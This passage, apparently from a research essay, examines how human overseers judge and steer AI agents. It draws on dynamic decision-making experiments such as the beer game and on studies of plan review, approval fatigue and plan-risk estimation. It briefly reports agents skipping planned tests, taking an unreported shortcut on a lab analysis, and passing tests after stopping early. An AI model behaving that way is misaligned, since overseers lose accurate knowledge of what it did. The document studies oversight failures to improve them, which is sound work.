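The choice of measure may affect reviewers even if they don't have to convert one into the other. *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows* (Spiller, 2021) proposes that people judge the same data differently depending on whether they see it as a stock or a flow. A manager who saw only new faults might give the agent more work, while one who saw only the backlog might switch it off just as it was improving. Showing both measures would make either reaction less likely.

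With those numbers, the reviewer can also work out how many repairs a day the company needs. If new faults stay at five a day after week 4, five repairs a day would stop the backlog from growing. Clearing all 98 faults in the next four weeks would take another 3.5 repairs a day, for a total of 8.5 a day.

If the agent checked fewer records each week, it could report fewer new faults even if it was making more, so the report should include how many records it checked. The report should also count failed repairs. If one repair in three didn't work, the agent would be fixing only two faults a day, and the backlog after four weeks would be 126, not 98.

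Someone who approves a plan before it runs doesn't have such figures yet, but can ask the agent to estimate them and to stop at a limit. For the original migration, the approver could ask how many exceptions each table is likely to produce and how many the agent expects to fix before it moves on. If each table produces 30 exceptions and the agent fixes 20, the file grows by 10 records per table. A rule to pause at 100 records would then stop the agent after the tenth table, with 20 still to copy.

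## Intervening in a process with delays and feedback

If the migration pauses at 100 exceptions, someone has to tell the agent what to do next. From then on the overseer is steering the process as well as judging it, and each instruction changes the results the overseer sees later.

The number of faults affects the overseer's instructions, which in turn affect the number of faults. This is a feedback loop, a chain of causes that leads from a quantity back to itself. There is usually also a delay between an action and its visible effect. A shower that responds slowly to the tap has both. The water is cold, so you turn the tap, and when nothing happens you turn it further, and then the water is too hot. Researchers call a system dynamically complex when feedback and delays make it hard to control, even if it has few parts.

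People who control a process with delays and feedback often neglect both the delays and the later effects of their own actions. This is called misperception of feedback, and the best-known evidence for it comes from the beer distribution game.

### The beer game

In the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students, each team has four players: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, a player receives beer from the supplier, ships beer to the customer, and decides how many cases to order. A delivery takes at least three weeks, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1 a week. The team with the lowest total cost wins.

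Sterman (1987) analysed 11 of these games in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*. Every player began with 12 cases and a steady flow of four cases a week. From week 5 on, consumers bought eight cases a week. Only the retailer could see this, and the rules forbade players to talk to each other.

The ideal response is to raise orders briefly to rebuild stocks, then settle at eight cases a week. Instead, orders peaked at an average of 15 cases a week for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories. An increase of four cases a week in the shops became an increase of 28 at the factory. Players ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and then had far too much. On average, the largest backlog was 35 cases and the largest stock was 40, usually about five weeks later.

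The average team's costs were $2,028, about ten times the $204 that Sterman calculated for sensible play. The true gap may be slightly larger, because Sterman dropped most of the 48 games he had records of for bookkeeping errors, which were a little more common in the worst games.

### Forgetting the orders already placed

Sterman found that a simple rule described most players' orders well:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

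If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. Here α is the share of the shortfall the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of outstanding orders the player takes into account. On average, the rule explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders.

Suppose a player expects to sell eight cases and has a target of 20, with four in stock and 12 on order. With α at one-quarter, a player who counts all outstanding orders sees a shortfall of four and orders nine cases. One who ignores them sees a shortfall of 16 and orders 12. The second player will order too much again next week, because the beer still won't have arrived.

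In Sterman's simulations, the best value of β, the fraction of outstanding orders a player takes into account, was 1. The players' average was 0.34, and only five of them were above two-thirds. Sterman compares overlooking outstanding orders to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come yet.

One factory player ignored outstanding orders and tried to make up about two-thirds of the shortfall each week. Orders from that player peaked at 50 cases, and the factory ended up with 69 cases in stock just as its customer cut back to about five a week. Another factory player, whose customer's orders also reached 50, accounted for all outstanding orders. This player's orders varied less than the customer's, which helped stabilize the system.

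Players rarely saw how they had contributed to this. After the game, Sterman asked them to sketch how consumer demand had changed. Most drew it rising to a peak of 12 to 40 cases and then collapsing, and many blamed their results on erratic customers. Some didn't believe the real figures when they saw them. When asked how to do better, many wanted better forecasts of demand, but even a perfect forecast wouldn't stop someone who ignores outstanding orders from ordering too much.

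### Other systems that people struggle to control

*A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) tested whether feedback and delays make a process harder to control. MIT students adjusted a factory's production over 30 rounds. In some games production also affected sales, and Diehl varied the strength and delay of that effect. When production didn't affect sales, the best possible cost was on average about 70% of what the students incurred. With the strongest effects, it was about 48%. The length of the delay made no measurable difference, but only nine students completed the experiment.

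*Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) later found that people performed worse as delays grew longer and as feedback grew stronger. This suggests that an overseer will find it hardest to steer an agent that responds strongly to instructions but shows the results late.

Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, gave each of 83 people, mostly from Norway's fisheries sector, a simulated fish stock of their own. This ruled out a common explanation for overfishing, which is that each crew takes as much as it can because nobody owns the fish. On average, participants still built fleets with 60% more capacity than they needed and reduced the fish to 15% below the best level.

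Better information helped only some people in a similar task. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (Moxnes, 1996), participants set quotas for reindeer in a district where the animals had eaten most of the lichen. Everyone set quotas that were too high. Ten of the participants who had exact figures on how fast lichen regrows brought their quotas within the optimal range in the third or fourth year, but only one participant without the figures did.

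The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied failures of this kind with simulations, including one in which participants ran a small town called Lohhausen as mayor. Strohhecker's *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure* reports that Dörner and Reichert also asked people to control the temperature of a refrigerated warehouse by hand, and that people failed at this too. People can therefore fail at such tasks even when they have only one variable to control.

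### What practice and incentives change

People learn the beer game if they play it often enough. In Fu and Gonzalez's *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, 20 people each played the distributor 20 times, while a computer played the other three roles. Average costs fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the last.

Half the participants thought aloud during those three games. In the first game, they referred to their own stock or backlog about 17 times on average, and to the beer on its way only twice. By the last, they referred to their stock or backlog about five times and to the beer on its way, which Sterman's players had neglected, about seven times. They also planned ahead more often.

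In a second experiment, Fu and Gonzalez removed most of the information that players didn't need, such as the other players' stocks, but still showed the beer on its way. The average cost of the first game was $218 instead of $372. By the twentieth game, the average cost was $86 and the advantage had almost disappeared. A less cluttered screen seems to replace some practice, which matters because an overseer may never supervise the same process 20 times.

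These conditions were easier than Sterman's. The computer players passed demand along without exaggerating it, and demand rose and fell in the same sequence in every game, though the timing of each change shifted by up to two weeks. Participants could therefore learn the pattern as well as the skill. *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) examines how delays can also make learning harder. If an instruction's results appear several steps later, along with the results of three other instructions, the overseer can't easily tell which instruction worked.

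There is less evidence about whether larger monetary rewards improve decisions. Sterman's players each staked $1, and Sterman cites earlier experiments in which larger rewards did not improve decisions and sometimes made them worse. But those experiments didn't involve controlling a system with delays, and none of the beer games discussed here compared different rewards.

Changing the display may not be enough either. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (Atkins, Wood and Rutgers, 2002) compared presenting results as tables and as graphs. Participants' explanations showed that they had noticed what made the task complex, but they couldn't deal with it effectively in either format.

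### Whether the comparison is fair

The claim that people did ten times worse than they should have compares them with a benchmark of $204, the lowest cost a team could achieve in simulations if all four players followed Sterman's rule with the same settings. Sterman couldn't calculate the best possible play because the game is too complex. The simulated players had no more information during the game than the real ones, but Sterman chose their settings by testing them on the actual pattern of demand. They also had sensible teammates, whereas a real factory player whose distributor panics can't reach the benchmark alone.

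Later experiments removed some of the conditions that players could blame. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told all the players how likely each level of demand was and eliminated the usual business reasons for uneven orders. Orders still varied more at each stage closer to the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Other players can't be the whole explanation either, because participants in Sterman's investment game, described in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), played alone, with full information and no time limit, and still produced large cycles.

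Strohhecker compares people with simple rules instead of an ideal player. Business students managed the production of a pump part for 26 simulated weeks, with a delay of about three weeks between starting a batch and having it in stock. One rule was to produce exactly as many parts as customers had just ordered. Of the 72 students with usable results, 39 did better than this rule and 33 did worse. Another rule was to produce 1,000 parts every week until week 22, whatever happened, and 27 students did worse than that. Many of the students would therefore have done better by intervening less, though intervening helped most of them.

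It is less clear how much expertise helps. Sterman's players included senior executives as well as undergraduates, and Moxnes's participants mostly worked in the industry they were simulating. Experts may still do better than novices in real settings, since a simulation may leave out cues they rely on. Fu and Gonzalez point out that air traffic controllers manage very complex systems well. But controllers usually see an aircraft respond soon after an instruction, while the results of an instruction to an agent may take days to check.

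### Whether understanding accumulation helps

A player has to understand accumulation to see why beer on order matters, so people who avoid stock-flow failure might be much better at managing stocks. Strohhecker tested this by giving the students in the pump experiment five written problems about accumulation, including the bathtub and a version of the department store. The students scored 49% on average.

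Students with higher scores had lower costs in the game, but the correlation was only about 0.31, so the scores accounted for about a tenth of the differences in cost. Strohhecker also controlled for intelligence and for grades in economics and business courses, using the 63 students with complete records. The remaining link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Understanding accumulation may still help despite this result. The sample was small, and students who scored well on the written problems also tended to have higher intelligence scores and grades, which makes the effects hard to separate. But a company shouldn't assume that reviewers who learn to solve bathtub problems will then steer an agent well, because they would also need practice with delays.

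### An overseer who corrects too often

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, but Sterman's rule can show how an overseer might make a similar mistake. Suppose that after the migration, the agent merges duplicate customer records in one batch a day. Its matching rule is too strict, so it misses 80 duplicates in every batch. The overseer can adjust the matching rule on a numerical scale, and loosening it by one point makes the agent merge one more pair per batch. If the overseer loosens it by more than 80 points in total, the agent will start merging records that belong to different people.

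The company's staff need three days to check a batch, so each morning's report describes the batch from three days earlier. The overseer seems cautious, correcting for only half the faults in each report, and each correction takes effect the next day.

The table shows the number of missed merges in each batch. A negative number means the agent merged that many pairs of different people. Pending corrections are those the overseer has made that haven't yet shown up in a report.

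| Day | Report seen if the overseer ignores pending corrections | Actual result if the overseer ignores them | Actual result if the overseer counts a third of them | Actual result if the overseer counts all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 7 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | −80 | −44 | 5 |
| 7 | −40 | −100 | −44 | 1 |
| 9 | −100 | −40 | −10 | 0 |
| 11 | −80 | 60 | 22 | 0 |
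| 13 | 10 | 120 | 27 | 0 |

The overseer who ignores pending corrections loosens the rule by 40 points on day 1 and another 40 on day 2. By day 3 the rule is exactly right, but that day's report still shows 80 missed duplicates, so the overseer keeps loosening the rule until day 5. The agent is soon combining 100 pairs of different customers a day. When the reports show this, the overseer tightens the rule for too long, and by day 13 the agent is missing 120 duplicates, more than at the start.

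An overseer who counts a third of the pending corrections, about the share that the average beer game player counted, gets smaller swings but doesn't prevent them. One who counts every pending correction never overshoots, and could safely correct for all 80 faults on the first day.

Smaller corrections also help. If the overseer ignored pending corrections but corrected for only a quarter of the faults each day, the agent would wrongly merge at most about 30 pairs a day, and the swings would gradually die out. But the rule wouldn't be right until day 5.

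The agent would look erratic from the reports alone. The overseer might conclude that it had become unreliable, much as the beer players blamed their customers, and replace it with another agent that would behave the same way under the same instructions. It would be better to first compare the dates of the instructions with the dates of the swings.

The agent's own corrections can make the swings worse. If it reads the same reports and also corrects for half the faults, the two corrections add up to the full amount every day. Each might look moderate, but together they would produce much larger swings than those in the table.

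An overseer has options that the beer players lacked. Customers kept ordering beer every week, but the company can often pause an agent, or leave its settings alone for three days until the reports reflect the last correction. The overseer can also give instructions that have no further effect when repeated. If the overseer tells the agent three times to set the rule at 80 points above its original level, the rule changes only once, whereas repeating "be less strict" may loosen it each time.

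## What people do when they review agents' plans

Suppose an overseer approves the 40-step migration and it fails badly. Perhaps the overseer never read the step that deletes the old database. Perhaps they read every step but didn't know that some tables use local time, because the plan doesn't mention it. Perhaps they knew about the small risk at each of the forty steps but still thought the combined risk was very low.

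These mistakes call for different remedies. Someone who isn't reading needs less to review, someone who lacks information needs a more informative plan, and someone who combines risks badly needs help with the arithmetic. The laboratory experiments on chance, growth and accumulation mostly test how people combine information they already have. Researchers who study people reviewing AI agents' work have mainly found that reviewers aren't reading or that they lack information.

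### Trusting flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking flights and paying off a credit card. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 and worked in a simulation. It followed a written plan for each task, and three of the six plans had flaws. One group could edit the plans. Another could check each action before the agent took it, and correct or replace it. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

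Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Among the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, about 87% trusted the flawed plans and about 87% trusted the good ones.

Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. The researchers marked down the credit card plan, but the agent still completed that task correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs. The currency task is a better test of people's judgment. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. About 85% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it.

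The people who could edit plans had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial and had a button for splitting steps, but only about one in nine of them ended up with both transactions. People who could only check individual actions never did, because the software didn't let them add a missing one. An overseer who approves an agent's commands one at a time can similarly fail to notice that a necessary command is missing, because every command they see can be fine.

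In the trip-planning task, the plan was correct but the agent usually carried it out badly. About 81% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the trip right only about 5% of the time when nobody checked its actions, and about 23% when people did.

### When editing makes a plan worse

People also made good plans worse. The three correct plans started with the top quality score of 5, and their average scores fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded about 92% of the time with the original plan and about 78% when people could edit it.

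Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time on its own, 53% when people checked its actions, 47% when they could edit its plans, and 56% when they could do both. These differences could easily be due to chance, but people who could edit plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. They were also less confident in the plans than people who accepted them as given. One participant who found planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

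GPT-3.5 is far behind current models. The participants were online workers who earned an extra five pence for each good plan or correct result, and someone booking their own flights would presumably take more care. On the other hand, better agents write fewer bad plans, so a reviewer today has fewer mistakes to catch and more good plans that they could make worse.

### Choosing the better of two plans

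Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people can do the easier of the rater's jobs, telling which of two plans will work better. They built a website called Planorama, where 126 people used AI-written plans to answer 300 maths and trivia questions. For each question, people saw two plans and said which would help them more. The website then gave them one of the two at random, and they had three minutes to follow it using a calculator or a search tool.

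The study collected 5,584 comparisons between plans and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if people answered more accurately and quickly with it, after adjusting for each person's skill. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions. With 300 questions in all, neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o did only slightly better as a judge, with 58.7% for maths and 56.3% for trivia.

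Part of this poor result may be due to noisy measurement. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the researchers must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful, which would pull even a perfect judge's score towards 50%. But the labels did carry some information, because when an AI agent followed the same trivia plans, the plan that worked better for the agent was also the better one for people 62.7% of the time. Individuals weren't choosing well for themselves either, since they did about equally well with the plan they had preferred and the one they had rejected.

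Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. Some plans had flaws that showed up only in use. For example, one question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. People preferred a plan to look this up in a single search, but when one person tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the right answer.

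Other plans appealed to people simply because they read well. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton, people preferred a plan for finding his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned his "major films". Five people went to the wrong page because of the preferred plan's wording, and accuracy with that plan was 67%, compared with 100% for the plainer one. For one maths problem, everyone chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary rounding step.

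People also liked familiar methods. One question gave a basketball player's points over 15 games and asked for the average number of three-pointers per game. Most people preferred to find the total for all the games and then divide. Only 30% of those who followed that plan were right, compared with 100% of those whose plan used per-game figures from the start. Both methods are valid, so people would have had to predict their own mistakes to choose the better one.

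People tended to prefer plans with fewer steps. Shorter plans were associated with better results on trivia questions but not on maths questions. Raters therefore notice a plan's length, but this doesn't show that they treat each extra step as an extra risk. They may also prefer shorter plans because those are less work for the person carrying them out.

The main reason for caution in applying Planorama to agents is that its participants carried out the steps themselves, while people overseeing agents don't. The plans were also short and came from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Still, maths and trivia questions are much easier to assess than a database migration, yet people had very little success in telling which plan would work better.

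### How closely people read

People may read plans less carefully at work than in an experiment, where they know that someone is studying them. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who write software with AI agents. Six of them described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or moving straight on. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but later inspected the code line by line. Another read at most one page.

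Five of the ten had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. That can be sensible, but it has drawbacks. The developer who read only one page said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them half an hour when they released the software. Another said that constant requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

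Approval rates alone can't show how often people approve plans carelessly. Felder and colleagues cite figures from the deployment of HULA, a system that writes code only after an engineer approves its plan. Engineers approved 82% of the plans that HULA successfully generated, but they may have done so because they reviewed carelessly or because those plans were good.

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that people take plans more seriously than individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of requests to run a command or take another single action. Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would reject few of them. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a change. But the 39% rejection rate shows that they don't approve every plan automatically.

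Anthropic measured how well people review commands by paying 1,053 testers to work on a coding project and replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. In all, 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

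Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have few consequences for them. People who had seen 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest anyway, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Even if the true figures are much better, they are a bad sign for the migration, where the command to delete the old database comes last, after dozens of harmless ones.

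A few studies follow reviewers over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, from 400 people who had each done at least ten. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got used to approving agents' code and inspected it less. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the agents were improving throughout 2025. Without a measure of the code's quality, nobody can tell how much of the change was a mistake.

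Experienced users of Claude Code also approve fewer actions by hand. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it at least 750 times did so in over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study. Part of this increase may come from people changing the settings to suit them, since the product asks for approval of every action by default (text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

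The same users interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, and the rate rose from 5% to about 9%. They may have shifted from approving each action to watching the run and stepping in when something looked wrong. That could be an improvement if they were watching, but the 17 developers interviewed in mid-2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents work. These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so they had less reason to watch than someone overseeing a migration. Twelve of them also worked at the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

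### What the plan leaves out

Careful reading can't reveal a problem that depends on facts missing from the plan, as with the charity's matching rule. One developer in the Waypoint interviews described a plan that relied on a connection between two systems. A network rule made the connection impossible, but the rule was buried in another team's documentation. Another developer said some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Several developers checked whether the agent had understood their request, which is easier than checking whether its proposal would work.

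Reviewers also can't tell from a plan how well the agent will carry it out. In He and colleagues' experiment, the agent got the wrong result about a third of the time even when the plan had the top score. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right action but gave it a wrong setting, and in nearly all the others it failed to produce a valid action. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts to follow the least helpful plans. Most of these failures, by people and by an AI agent, also came from carrying out correct steps badly.

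Many developers still judge an agent's work by its plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports that participants often assumed the agent had done what its plan said, which saved them some effort in reviewing the code. One participant, who said "I don't care what it does in between," looked only at the plan and the final result.

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a biology laboratory where scientists were testing agents on routine analyses. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The scientists expected it to calculate an average for each fly and then average those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer was close enough to pass. The scientists discovered the shortcut only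 when they examined how the agent had worked.

Another error they describe would affect every result in an analysis. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label ends up attached to the wrong frame of the video, but the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

Passi and Singh studied a single laboratory, where the scientists checked agents for a living and had designed the tasks themselves. Most overseers would be less likely to find such errors. Reading the full record isn't a realistic solution either. When researchers asked the multi-agent system Magentic-One which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words.

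### A plan that is easier to review

Felder and colleagues used their interviews to design Waypoint, a program that presents an agent's plan in a fixed structure. It lists the plan's assumptions with the evidence for them, the main decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected, and the tests each stage must pass. Technical details stay hidden until the reviewer opens them. Reviewers can comment on any part of the plan or reject an assumption, and the agent then revises the plan.

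Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in Waypoint and another in the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both plans were for adding a feature to a bookmark manager that none of the developers had worked on. Reviews averaged 18.0 minutes with Waypoint, including the time the agent spent on revisions, and 8.2 minutes without it.

The extra time changed what developers asked for. With Waypoint, they made 20 requests for tests or evidence, up from 6 without it, and 15 requests to correct or add to what the software should do, up from 7. Requests about the plan's presentation fell from 12 to 7. Reviewing was still uneven, and in seven of the 32 sessions the developer asked for nothing.

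The developers felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. A format that makes people more confident without helping them understand could lead them to approve more bad plans. The quiz had only three questions and the study only 16 people, though, so the researchers could easily have missed a real improvement.

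After the sessions, agents carried out all 32 plans. They also built each feature eight times without a reviewed plan. All 48 versions passed every test of the required features, so the results can't show that reviewing the plans prevented failures. But the tests did not cover everything. One version built from an ordinary plan passed even though the agent stopped before making the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

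A more useful comparison is how often the agents did what the developers had asked them to add. With Waypoint plans, they followed 31 of the 33 requests that the researchers could check, but with ordinary plans they followed only 11 of 18. Most of the failures were tests or final checks that the ordinary plan included but the agent never did. So even with current coding agents, an approved plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out a planned check.

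The two groups of requests were different, and Waypoint also changed how the agents worked after approval, so the clearer plan may not be the only reason for the better results. Carrying out the plans took longer with Waypoint, at 21.7 minutes on average instead of 15.0, and cost $4.15 instead of $3.29. That may not be worthwhile for a small bug fix, but ten more minutes of review would be worthwhile for the migration if they led someone to ask how the old tables store times.

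### Telling the causes apart

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test are the best evidence that people approve things without reading them properly. Each command was clearly harmful on its own, so nobody had to work out how several risks combine. In the network rule and fruit fly examples, people lacked information, and reading the plan more carefully would not have revealed the problem. The currency task is harder to classify because people who could edit the plan had the information they needed, but they may have skimmed the plan, forgotten the rule, or not seen that it applied.

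We can't learn much from these studies about how reviewers combine risks. He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a plan, and someone who answers yes might think it has a 60% or a 99% chance of working. Planorama's users only had to choose the better plan. None of these researchers varied the number of steps in an agent's plan, or the reliability of each step, and asked reviewers how likely the plan was to succeed.

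An experiment of this kind would need plans with a known success rate. Researchers could have an agent run each plan many times from the same starting point and count the successes, so the rate would reflect any mistakes the agent repairs. They would need around 340 runs to measure a success rate of about 67% to within five percentage points. They could vary how reliable the steps are by using stronger or weaker models.

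Reviewers would then read each plan and estimate how many runs out of 100 would succeed, with a bonus for accuracy. If the steps fail independently and the agent repairs nothing, the correct answers look like this:

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% |

Reviewers who average the steps would give the same answer for both lengths of plan.

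A longer plan also takes longer to read, so people might do worse on it just because they skim. To separate the causes, researchers could give different reviewers different versions of the same plan:

- An ordinary version, which reviewers read at their own pace.
- A version with questions about the steps, which reviewers must answer correctly before they give an estimate.
- A version with the same questions that also states how reliable each step is and which mistakes the agent can notice and undo.

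If the questions alone made the estimates more accurate, reviewers of the ordinary version probably weren't reading closely enough. Any further improvement from the reliability figures would show how much the missing information mattered. The remaining errors would mostly come from combining the risks badly.

The experiment should use people who review agents' plans at work, since they may have learned from past failures. Inventing plans and stating the reliability of each step would be easier, but it would largely repeat the whisky production line experiment with a longer line. It would not show whether reviewers can tell from the words "convert dates and currencies" that the step is likely to go wrong.

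## Does the laboratory evidence carry over to rating plans?

Suppose the company's agent offers two plans for the migration. The short plan has five large steps, each 95% reliable, and the long plan has 40 small steps, each 99% reliable. If the agent corrects no errors, the short plan succeeds 77% of the time and the long one 67%. But someone who judges the plans step by step will think the long one is safer, because each of its steps is less likely to fail.

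The worry that raters will choose the long plan, and that agents will get worse as a result, rests on five premises:

1. A plan's risk depends on how its errors combine.
2. People misjudge such combinations when they work unaided.
3. People who rate agents' plans work largely unaided.
4. Their misjudgement changes which plans they prefer or approve.
5. Training on their ratings strengthens the fault.

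The argument is strongest when a person approves a long plan after only reading it. It is weaker for training, because developers can often judge finished runs instead of plans, and because it isn't clear that raters prefer plans with too many steps.

### Agents that repair their mistakes

Current agents replan and recover from errors, so multiplying the reliabilities of the steps can overstate a plan's risk. If the agent repaired 80% of its errors in both plans, the short plan would succeed 95% of the time and the long one 92%. The short plan would still be better, but choosing the long one would lower the chance of success by three percentage points instead of ten.

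Repairs could also make the long plan the better one, since mistakes in small steps are often easier to notice and undo. If the agent could repair nothing in the short plan, the long plan would become better once the agent repaired about 36% of the errors in it. The range of recovery rates that Duan and colleagues measured includes 36%, so this is quite possible. A rater who prefers the long plan may therefore be right, though the reason would be that its errors can be repaired, not that each step looks safer.

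The plan's risk still depends on how errors combine. But the rater now also has to judge which errors the agent will catch.

### What reviewers can learn from experience

A reviewer who knows how often similar plans have worked doesn't need to combine the steps' probabilities. If 34 of the last 50 migrations succeeded, the reviewer would naturally estimate 68%, which is almost exactly right for the long plan. Such records may be the best reason to doubt that the laboratory errors carry over, because people in the marble and production-line experiments didn't have them.

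But even a record of 50 migrations has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and it goes out of date when the company switches to a new model. It also gives the same 68% for both plans unless someone has sorted the old migrations by type of plan. Past success rates are therefore more useful for deciding whether to approve a plan than for choosing between two.

Experts might also have learned from feedback in their own field. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that repeated testing corrects poor judgement well in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. By that reasoning, a database engineer who has seen many migrations fail could have a good sense of how risky a long one is, even if they can't explain it.

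But it is often unclear why a run failed. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science read the full records of failed agent runs and looked for the step that caused each failure. When two of them examined the same run, they named the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the time their answers were more than 20 steps apart. An engineer who blames the wrong step will learn the wrong lesson about which steps are risky. Counting successes and failures is still enough to show an engineer that long plans fail more often than they seem likely to.

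### How much help raters have

Raters often have more to go on than the text of a plan. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of AI judges for agents that operate computers, three people independently labelled each finished run, using a website that let them review everything the agent had done. They had to work out what had happened, but they didn't have to predict anything. Labelling and rechecking took roughly 800 hours.

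In other projects, AI models do most of the rating. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges scored each agent run from 1 to 5 against written criteria. For some tasks, the criteria covered how well the agent recovered from errors. People checked a sample of 291 pairs of runs. Two people usually agreed on which run was better, though less often for complex planning than for refusals of unsafe requests.

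Using AI judges may not solve the problem. When tested on the finished collection, reward models and AI judges were much less accurate on long runs. They could see the complete record of each run, so judging a long plan before it is run is presumably even harder.

The assumption that raters work unaided is therefore doubtful for much of the data that developers use to train agents. It is much more likely to hold for people who approve plans, since they can't look at the result.

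### Choosing between plans and approving one

Misjudging risk doesn't always lead to the wrong choice. Suppose two plans have 40 steps each, and every step is 99% reliable in one plan and 98% reliable in the other. A rater who averages the steps will think the plans succeed 99% and 98% of the time. The true figures are 67% and 45%, but the rater will still choose the better plan.

Of two plans with the same number of steps, the one with the higher average step reliability can be less likely to succeed if one of its steps is much riskier than the rest. If nine steps of a ten-step plan always work and the other works half the time, the steps are 95% reliable on average, but the plan succeeds only 50% of the time. A ten-step plan whose steps are each 94% reliable succeeds 54% of the time.

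When the plans differ in length, the choice depends on how much the reviewer adjusts for length. This table assumes that a reviewer starts from the reliability of a single step and moves partway towards the correct answer. The company's rule is to approve only plans with at least an 80% chance of success.

| How far the reviewer adjusts | Estimate for 5 steps at 95% | Estimate for 40 steps at 99% | Preferred plan | Plans approved |
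|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 95% | 99% | Long | Both |
| A tenth of the way | 93% | 96% | Long | Both |
| Halfway | 86% | 83% | Short | Both |
| All the way (correct) | 77% | 67% | Short | Neither |

The reviewer has to move only about 28% of the way to prefer the right plan. Many people might not get that far, since most of the untrained students in the whisky experiment roughly averaged the steps, even though there were only four.

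Approving plans correctly takes much more adjustment than choosing the better one. A reviewer who adjusts halfway chooses the better plan but approves both, although neither meets the company's rule. A 40-step plan needs steps that are 99.4% reliable to meet that rule. A reviewer who averages the steps' reliability would approve a 40-step plan with steps that are 95% reliable, even though that plan succeeds only 13% of the time.

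The company could raise its threshold if it found that plans given a 95% chance of success succeed much less often than that. But a threshold that suits 40-step plans would be too strict for five-step ones.

Adding up the error rates works well for choosing between plans. The short plan's rates add up to 25 points and the long plan's to 40, so the short plan is better. If the long plan had 25 steps or fewer, it would be better.

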